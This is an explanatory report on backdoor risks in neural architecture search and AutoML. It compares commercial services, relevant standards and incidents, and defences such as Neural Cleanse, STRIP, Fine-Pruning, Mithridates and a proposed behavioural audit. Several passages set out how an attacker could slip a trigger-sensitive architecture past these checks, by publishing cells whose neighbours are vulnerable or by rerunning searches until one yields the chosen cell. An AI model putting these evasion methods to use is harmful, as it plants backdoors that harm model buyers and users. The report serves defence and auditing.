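Most AutoML products do less architecture design than Google's neural architecture search service. They take the customer's data, automatically choose a method and its settings, and return a trained model.

According to Google Cloud's *Train and use your own models*, its AutoML product still handles image classification, object detection, and prediction and forecasting from tables. Google Cloud shut down four older AutoML products in July and August 2024, AutoML Text in June 2025, and AutoML Video in July 2025. It directs former text and video users to Gemini, its family of large pretrained models. Its list of discontinued features does not include AutoML for images and tables or the separate search service, and its *Gemini Enterprise Agent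 Platform release notes* from late June to October 2026 do not announce that either will close.

The move to Gemini changes the risk for those customers. A company that adapts a pretrained model accepts the provider's architecture and starting weights together, instead of searching for an architecture or training one from scratch. An attacker upstream can therefore plant a backdoor through the weights, which is easier than doing it through the architecture alone.

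Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers two AutoML products, SageMaker Autopilot and SageMaker Canvas. AWS's *Automated ML, no-code, or low-code* describes Autopilot as preparing the data, selecting suitable algorithms, training models and tuning their settings. Autopilot chooses between existing algorithms rather than wiring a new cell, so the evidence on DARTS and NATS-Bench is of little use for judging its results.

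Microsoft announced in *Cognitive Services and Azure ML for dataflows will be fully retired* that it would remove AutoML from the data-preparation feature of Power BI, its business reporting software, by 15 September 2025. It recommends using the AutoML feature in Fabric, its data platform, which also selects models and settings. Microsoft's Azure cloud still has an AutoML service too, which runs many pipelines in parallel with different algorithms and parameters, according to AI Magazine's *Azure Machine Learning AutoML* (2026).

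### Whether customers can see the rejected candidates

Customers of Google's search service can see much of the search. The job output lists the trials started in the search stage, according to a copy of the API documentation hosted by Chromium. Another part of the API, documented in Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, returns the parameters of a given trial and lists the top trials. Customers can also keep an independent record, because every proposed architecture passes through a container that runs their code. A customer who suspected the service itself would have more reason to trust that record than the service's output.

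Google Cloud's *Tabular Workflow for End-to-End AutoML* is also fairly open. Customers can inspect the architectures it evaluated, restrict the types it may try, or skip the architecture search. Google Cloud logs the settings of the final model and of the tuning trials, but deletes these logs after 30 days by default, so a buyer who begins to suspect a model two months later may no longer have them.

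AWS's AutoML tool, Autopilot, provides a different kind of record. AWS's *ListCandidatesForAutoMLJob* documents a command that lists the candidates created for a job. Autopilot also produces a notebook of runnable code with every preprocessing step, algorithm and range of settings it suggests. According to AWS's *Find and run the candidate definition notebook*, running the whole notebook displays only the best candidate at the end. The list of candidates may show a buyer which algorithms were not chosen, but not alternative wirings of one network.

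These records include an attack success rate only if the customer has measured one. A list of rejected candidates can show that the search passed over a network as accurate as the winner, and the customer can then test the two against each other, but the list itself doesn't show which is easier to backdoor.

### Language models that design architectures

An ordinary search chooses from a list that someone wrote in advance, while a language model can write the list, or the network itself, as code. The 2026 system by Jeong and colleagues, which combines a language model with an ordinary search, scores candidates before they finish training. It could therefore have the same bias toward networks that learn quickly, in addition to any biases the language model acquired from the code it was trained on.

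Commercial agents may do something more limited. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI launches AI agent experience for model customization* (2026) announced an agent in May 2026 that helps customers adapt existing models, including by preparing data, choosing a model and comparing fine-tuning experiments. Using the agent could expose a customer to a poisoned starting model, but it does not search for architectures.

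Free-form code gives an attacker more options than a fixed search space does. A NATS-Bench cell cannot contain the checkerboard detector by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, but a language model can write any operation and any connection. If an attacker got such a detector into an example that the model copied, or into a library that its code imported, the detector could end up in the finished network. Testing the candidates for accuracy would not remove it, since it hardly affects the network's output on clean images.

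Generated code can also help the defender. It may include explanations of what each part is for, so an unexplained path from the input to the last layers would be a reason to look closer. This helps only if someone reads the code. Most teams won't review hundreds of networks proposed by an agent, but they need to review only the one they intend to use.

The 2021 and 2022 experiments used older search methods, so they provide little evidence about whether language models tend to design backdoor-prone networks without an attacker's help. For a fair test, an experimenter could have a language model and an evolutionary search each pick cells for accuracy from the NATS-Bench space, then train each cell several times and measure the ASR with newly fitted generators. The fixed space would keep the two methods comparable, and matching the cells by size and accuracy would show whether the language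 model's choices are unusually vulnerable. A second test, with free-form code, would be needed to show whether the language model adds risky connections of its own.

### Standards and law

The usual categories of attack fit tampered weights and data better than steered architectures. The 2025 edition of the adversarial machine learning taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, lists things an attacker may control, including training data, model parameters and source code. Someone who tampers with search software controls source code. The publisher of an EVAS cell is harder to classify, because they control neither the victim's data nor the victim's weights, and the published code can accurately describe an ordinary network.

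MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists modifying a model's architecture as a technique. This covers adding layers and inserting a separate network that changes the model's behaviour for certain inputs, which matches the checkerboard detector and Qi and colleagues' malicious subnetwork. EVAS fits better under the catalogue's broader category of supply-chain compromise, because it selects an architecture instead of modifying one.

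The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is relevant to architecture search even though it doesn't name it. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, against manipulated training data, manipulated pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and model flaws. A backdoor trigger is an input designed to cause a mistake, even if an architecture without weights is hardly a pretrained component. Annex IV requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to describe how the provider used pretrained systems or tools from third parties. A purchased search would plausibly count as such a tool, although the Annex does not specifically require a record of the architectures that the search rejected.

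### Evidence of real incidents

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* lists a few real-world incidents, none of which involved a manipulated architecture search. In December 2022, an attacker hijacked a software dependency of the test builds of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In February 2024, models containing malware turned up on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The list also includes structural backdoors in TrojAI, but these are not evidence of an attack, because TrojAI is a collection of models from two US agencies that serves as a benchmark for testing detectors.

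The survey's largest numbers come from Guardian, a scanner made by the security company Protect AI. In six months, Guardian examined 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. According to the survey's later discussion, this total covers unsafe and suspicious findings in general, and new detectors for architectural patterns contributed some of them. The survey's introduction can give the impression that all of them were architectural backdoors.

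Guardian flags *SoccerTwos.onnx*, among other files, as containing an architectural backdoor. According to the survey, no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the dormant branches in such files, so the survey treats the files as suspicious, not as confirmed attacks. Even a working trigger would not show that an architecture search produced the branch, because someone could have added it by hand or a tampered export tool could have inserted it when saving the model.

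The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A hand-built detector leaves a visible branch in the architecture, but a steered search can return the same cell as an untampered one, and the victim would see normal accuracy. If an attacker later fooled the model, an investigator would probably record the failure as an adversarial example and have no reason to ask how the architecture was chosen.

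## How to check an architecture that someone else or a program designed

Standard backdoor defences do little against EVAS. Pang and colleagues tried three, and the two designed to detect attacks also missed the same kind of trigger on ResNet18 and on random cells. A buyer learns more by training the architecture and several alternatives identically and comparing how easily a trigger generator fools each. Inspecting the design or the search record can reveal other kinds of tampering, but it will usually miss a vulnerable cell made of ordinary operations.

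### How three standard defences did against EVAS

Neural Cleanse examines the trained model. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign images from other classes to that class. An ordinary backdoor makes this change much smaller for one class than for the rest. Suppose the ten CIFAR-10 classes need changes of 9, 45, 50, 55, 58, 62, 66, 70, 75 and 80 pixels. The median is 60, and the median distance from it is 10. The class that needs only 9 pixels is 51 away from the median, and 51/10 = 5.1, which the usual statistical scaling reduces to a score of about 3.4. Neural Cleanse flags any class that needs an unusually small change and scores above 2, so it would flag this one.

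Neural Cleanse gave the EVAS network's target classes scores of 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.62 on CIFAR-100 and 0.67 on ImageNet16. Pang and colleagues attribute these low scores to Neural Cleanse looking for one trigger that works on every image, while EVAS makes a new trigger for each. The scores may also be low because Neural Cleanse compares classes with each other. Nobody trained the network toward a target class, and the attacker can choose any class later. If all the classes are equally easy to reach, none stands out, however sensitive the network is.

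STRIP blends each incoming image with clean images and measures the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the probability is spread across classes. A blend of a frog and a truck might get 50% for each class, an entropy of 0.69. If the frog carries an ordinary trigger for "bird", the trigger still dominates the blend, and the model might give 99% to "bird" and 1% to "frog", an entropy of 0.06. An input-aware trigger loses most of its effect when STRIP mixes in another image, so the entropy looks normal.

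STRIP's result is an AUROC, the probability that it rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the EVAS network, STRIP scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on the three datasets. Pang and colleagues also ran both detectors on the comparison networks, using CIFAR-10:

| Network | STRIP AUROC | Neural Cleanse score |
|---|---:|---:|
| EVAS cell | 0.49 | 0.90 |
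| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 1.11 |
| Random I | 0.52 | 1.13 |
| Random II | 0.51 | 1.51 |

The detectors failed on all four, so Pang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the triggers, not the architecture. A buyer therefore can't use a clean result from either detector to tell a vulnerable cell from a normal one.

Fine-Pruning tries to remove a backdoor without detecting it first. It assumes that backdoors use neurons that clean images rarely activate, so the defender removes those neurons and trains the remaining network on clean data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after.

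| Dataset | EVAS cell | Fall (points) | ResNet18 | Fall (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5% → 72.6% | 9.0 | 59.7% → 51.0% | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.0% → 54.6% | 6.4 | 53.5% → 38.5% | 15.0 |
| ImageNet16 | 55.8% → 32.6% | 23.3 | 42.3% → 27.6% | 14.7 |

Pang and colleagues say that Fine-Pruning had even less effect on the EVAS cell than on ResNet18. In percentage points, this is true only on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the ASR fell by nearly the same amount for both, and on ImageNet16 it fell much more for the EVAS cell. As a share of the starting ASR, the claim also holds on CIFAR-10, where the EVAS cell lost 11% and ResNet18 lost 15%, but not on ImageNet16.

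Pruning seems to have added little for the EVAS cell on the two CIFAR datasets. Fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 74.4% on CIFAR-10 and 53.5% on CIFAR-100. Pang and colleagues suggest that each trigger activates different neurons and that the vulnerability is spread across the whole network. They do not say whether they fitted a new generator to the pruned network. An attacker with the pruned weights could do that, and the ASR might rise again.

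These three defences date from 2018 and 2019. Many later ones change training so that a model doesn't learn from poisoned examples. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) lists several of these and their requirements. One slows training by a factor of 3 to 12, and another needs an ensemble of 1,000 models. When an EVAS victim trains on clean data, there are no poisoned examples for such defences to counter.

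Newer methods for reconstructing triggers might do better than Neural Cleanse. But a method flexible enough to reconstruct an input-aware trigger would do nearly the same job as the EVAS generator, so it would probably find a working trigger on ResNet18 too. Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in every model they searched, so a test that only checks whether a trigger exists would reject almost every model, when a buyer needs to know how much worse one architecture is than another.

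### Measuring resistance to poisoned data

Mithridates measures how many training examples an attacker must poison before a model learns a backdoor. It also searches for training settings that raise that number. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed it for engineers who collect data from many sources and don't know which attack to expect.

Testing every possible backdoor is impossible, so Mithridates uses one that is unusually easy to learn, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the primitive sub-task. The program covers 5% of an image's values with a random pattern and gives the image a fixed label. In a CIFAR-10 image, the pattern covers about 154 of the 3,072 values (1,024 pixels in three colours). Real backdoors normally use smaller or more complicated triggers and need more poisoned data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider it pointless for an attacker to use a larger pattern, because a patch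 covering 2% to 10% of an image can fool an unpoisoned model.

The program trains models with different amounts of this poison and measures how often they give the attacker's label to images with the pattern. The resistance point is the amount at which this rate stops rising quickly. In practice, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the amount at which the rate reaches the midpoint between its lowest and highest values. For example, if the rate is 10% without poison and 100% when all the data are poisoned, the midpoint is 55%. If two poisoned images give a rate of 20% and three give 58%, the resistance point is about three images. The actual resistance point for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was also about three images, or 0.006% of the 50,000 training images.

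The full procedure has four stages:

1. The program searches for training settings that give high clean accuracy. The experiments used 99 models for this.
2. It measures the resistance point with those settings, which took 27 models.
3. It poisons twice that amount of data and searches again, this time for settings that keep clean accuracy high and the sub-task's success low. This took 360 models.
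4. It measures the resistance point again with the new settings.

That makes about 500 models. At 8 to 10 minutes per model on CIFAR-10, the whole procedure takes roughly 65 to 85 GPU hours.

If a search tool can handle only one goal, the program combines clean accuracy $A_{clean}$ and sub-task success $A_{sub}$ into a single score:

$$c\,A_{clean} - (1-c)\,A_{sub}$$

An engineer who would give up 3 points of accuracy to lower the sub-task's success by 100 points sets $c = 100/103 \approx 0.97$. Settings with 87% accuracy and 5% sub-task success then score 84.2, higher than the 83.6 for settings with 89% accuracy and 90% sub-task success.

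The search covered ordinary settings such as the learning rate, batch size and optimiser, and simple regularisers such as random label noise. These were the results:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Resistance point (share of training data) | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 3.4× |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 3.9× |
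| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 5.3× |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 2.5× |
| RTE (text) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 3.9× |

With the new settings, four more realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10 also needed 2.7 to 3.7 times as much poison. For a one-pixel trigger, the number of poisoned images needed rose from 97 to 294. Larger increases in resistance greatly reduced accuracy. Raising the primitive resistance point by a factor of 9.3 lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, and raising it by a factor of 104 lowered accuracy by 42.4 points.

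Even the moderate gains in resistance can reduce accuracy on rare classes, because settings that stop a model from learning from a few poisoned images also stop it from learning from a few genuine ones. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat images from CIFAR-10, the resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats.

They also tried a small architecture search, which they call a toy example. The network had two convolutional and two linear layers, and the search varied features such as filter size and the activation function. On FashionMNIST, the resistance point rose from 0.028% to 0.192%, or from about 17 images to 115, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Changing the training settings alone had raised the resistance point by a factor of 3.4 and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points.

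This suggests that resistance to poisoning can be a useful goal for an architecture search, but the evidence is one experiment on an easy dataset. The FashionMNIST baseline is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives 0.27% and its table gives 0.035%. The architecture found for accuracy alone had a slightly lower resistance point than the fixed network, 17 images compared with 21. We would expect this if ordinary searches favour networks that are easy to poison, but a four-image difference between single runs could easily be chance.

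A buyer could also compare architectures by finding the resistance point of each under the same training settings. This would be a good test of the deeper DARTS cells, which resisted TrojanNN better than the original but lost more accuracy to wrong labels. Each architecture would take about 27 training runs, or more if the buyer repeats them. Repeating them matters because a resistance point of three images may depend on which three images the program poisons.

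The resistance point does not directly measure how sensitive a network is to triggers after clean training. Mithridates uses a random pattern in its primitive sub-task, while EVAS fits its triggers to the finished network. If the random pattern already works without poisoning, Mithridates replaces it with another, because the test is meant to measure what the model learns from poison. An EVAS audit would record that success instead. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also exclude supply-chain attacks and natural backdoors from their threat model. An architecture could have a high resistance point and still be easy for a trigger generator to fool.

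### A behavioural audit

To measure sensitivity after clean training, a buyer can carry out the attacker's preparation and compare the result with other architectures:

1. Choose at least three reference architectures with similar size and clean accuracy. They should include a well-known hand-designed network and other cells from the same search space.
2. Discard any weights that came with the candidate. Train the candidate and the references on the same trusted data, at least five times each with different random seeds.
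3. Freeze each trained network and fit a new trigger generator to it. Use the same generator design, training time, target classes and limit on how much of the image may change.
4. Measure the ASR on test images that don't already belong to the target class.
5. Compare the candidate's average ASR, and the spread of its results, with those of the references.

With four references and five seeds, this takes 25 networks and 25 generators. The published NATS-Bench accuracies help in choosing references. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* provides a dataset of clean and adversarial accuracy for many cells from NAS-Bench-201. A buyer could use it to avoid unusually weak or strong references, though its networks were trained on adversarial examples, and the ranking may differ after clean training.

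The published EVAS experiment is a small version of this audit, with three references and one run per network. On CIFAR-10, the references had ASRs of 59.7%, 53.2% and 47.0%, which average 53.3% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The EVAS cell's ASR was 81.5%, which is 28 points, or more than four standard deviations, above that average. The gap was 18.5 points (about 3.7 standard deviations) on ImageNet16 and 13.3 points (2.4 standard deviations) on CIFAR-100. A buyer with these numbers would have good reason to reject the cell or at least to repeat the runs.

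A buyer who compared the EVAS cell with only one reference could have reached a different decision. On CIFAR-100, the cell's ASR was only 7.4 points above ResNet18's. Repeated measurements of the same cells suggest that one ASR has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$ points. The 7.4-point gap is only 1.3 times that. Using a single reference can also raise a false alarm. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18's ASR was 12.7 points above Random II's, more than twice the standard deviation of the difference, so a buyer who compared only those two might have concluded that somebody had tampered with ResNet18.

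More seeds reduce the uncertainty. With $n$ runs of each architecture, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

$$4\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With five runs the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a gap of 7.4 points would be nearly three times as large. The 4-point figure for variation between runs is rough, so a buyer should re-estimate it from the audit's own runs. The buyer should also look at the individual results. A candidate that usually has an ASR of 55% but reaches 85% in one run out of five averages 61%, which looks unremarkable. In that case, the buyer should check the particular trained network they plan to use.

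Two more tests need no further training. In the first, the buyer tries a generator fitted to one seed of the candidate on the other seeds, which shows what an attacker could do without the buyer's weights. In the second, the buyer tries generators fitted to the references on the candidate. If those work equally well, the weakness probably comes from the data rather than the candidate's structure.

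No accepted limit on ASR exists, but a buyer choosing between equally accurate architectures can take the one with the lowest ASR. With many candidates, some will have low or high ASRs by chance, so the buyer should confirm the choice with new seeds.

The audit may also miss a hand-built trigger detector. The formula for the checkerboard detector is almost flat around grey pixels, so gradients there give a generator little information about the black-and-white pattern that would work. Finding such a detector requires inspecting the architecture's structure.

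### Changing an operation at random

Changing one operation in the cell before training looks like an easy way to protect against EVAS, because the cell's high ASR may depend on a precise combination of operations. A NATS-Bench cell allows 24 such changes, and Pang and colleagues published results covering 12 of them for the EVAS cell. After the change, ASR ranged from 27.0% to 62.4% and averaged about 50%, and two results were above ResNet18's 59.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 93.1%, compared with 94.3% for the original cell.

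Part of this fall could have happened without the change, if the original ASR came from an unusual training run. A random change can also make a safe cell worse. Each of the EVAS cell's 24 neighbours can be changed in 24 ways, and one of those changes produces the EVAS cell.

An attacker who expects the change can choose a cell whose neighbours are vulnerable. On NATS-Bench this takes hardly any extra computation, because once the attacker has scored every cell, they only have to average the scores of each cell's 24 neighbours.

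The 32 versions of the EVAS cell show how this could work. Suppose the defender changes the size of one of the five convolutions at random. If the attacker publishes the most vulnerable version, the average ASR after the change is 54%. If the attacker instead publishes the version with a 3-by-3 convolution on 1→2, the ASR is only 57.2% before the change but averages 70% after it, because two of the five possible changes produce the two most vulnerable cells of the 32.

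These are single measurements, and the attacker's advantage might shrink if the defender chose among all 24 changes. But the published cell would look safer than ResNet18 in an audit, so the buyer should make the change first and then audit the result.

A random choice among more options would be harder to prepare for. The buyer could list many cells with good clean accuracy and pick one at random. This gives up little accuracy on NATS-Bench, where random search came close to the best cell. The buyer would then no longer need the supplier's architecture.

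### Permitted operations, search logs and repeated searches

A program can easily compare the finished network with a list of permitted operations and reject the network if it contains any others. This check would catch the noise and dropout that Saxena and colleagues added to ENAS. To catch the checkerboard detector, the list should also specify which connections are permitted, because the detector needs its own path from the image to a late layer.

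An automatic check is safer than having someone read the design. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* cites a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added subgraph. The check should cover the exported file as well as the source code, since the survey also reports cases in which a tampered tool added a dormant subgraph to an ordinary architecture only when saving it.

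The EVAS cell would pass all of these checks because it uses only operations from the standard NATS-Bench list, in the usual places.

A signed search log could reveal more. It would record the code, the random seed, and every candidate with its score, and the signature would show whether anyone had changed the log afterwards. An accurate log of an EVAS search would expose the attack, because each score would be the condition number of a trigger generator. If the attacker replaced those scores with clean accuracies, a buyer could detect this crude forgery because the search would often have chosen a less accurate parent over a more accurate one in the same sample.

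However, a signature only proves who signed the log and that it hasn't changed since. A dishonest supplier could find a vulnerable cell in private, run an ordinary accuracy search with one seed after another until it returned that cell, and then sign and publish only the log of the successful run, which would be complete and accurate. If the vulnerable cell were among the 65 most accurate, about 1% of the distinct cells in NATS-Bench, and each run were equally likely to return any of those 65, the supplier would need 65 runs on average. These runs would require almost no training because the search could use the accuracies already published in NATS-Bench.

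Repeating the search with the same code and seed would then reproduce the vulnerable cell and make it look legitimate. Repeating it with different seeds wouldn't show whether the supplier was honest either, because under the same assumption, an honest supplier's cell would appear in none of ten new runs about 86% of the time. Searches that don't train their candidates may be even less consistent, since Coalson and colleagues found that such searches return architectures that perform about as well as randomly chosen ones.

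Repeating a search is more useful if the buyer chooses the seed after the supplier has fixed the code and the search space, because the supplier then can't try seeds in private. The buyer should also compute the scores with their own code, since a tampered score would bias every run in the same direction. These steps keep the supplier from choosing the architecture, but an ordinary search can still return a trigger-sensitive cell by accident, so the buyer has to audit the new cell too.
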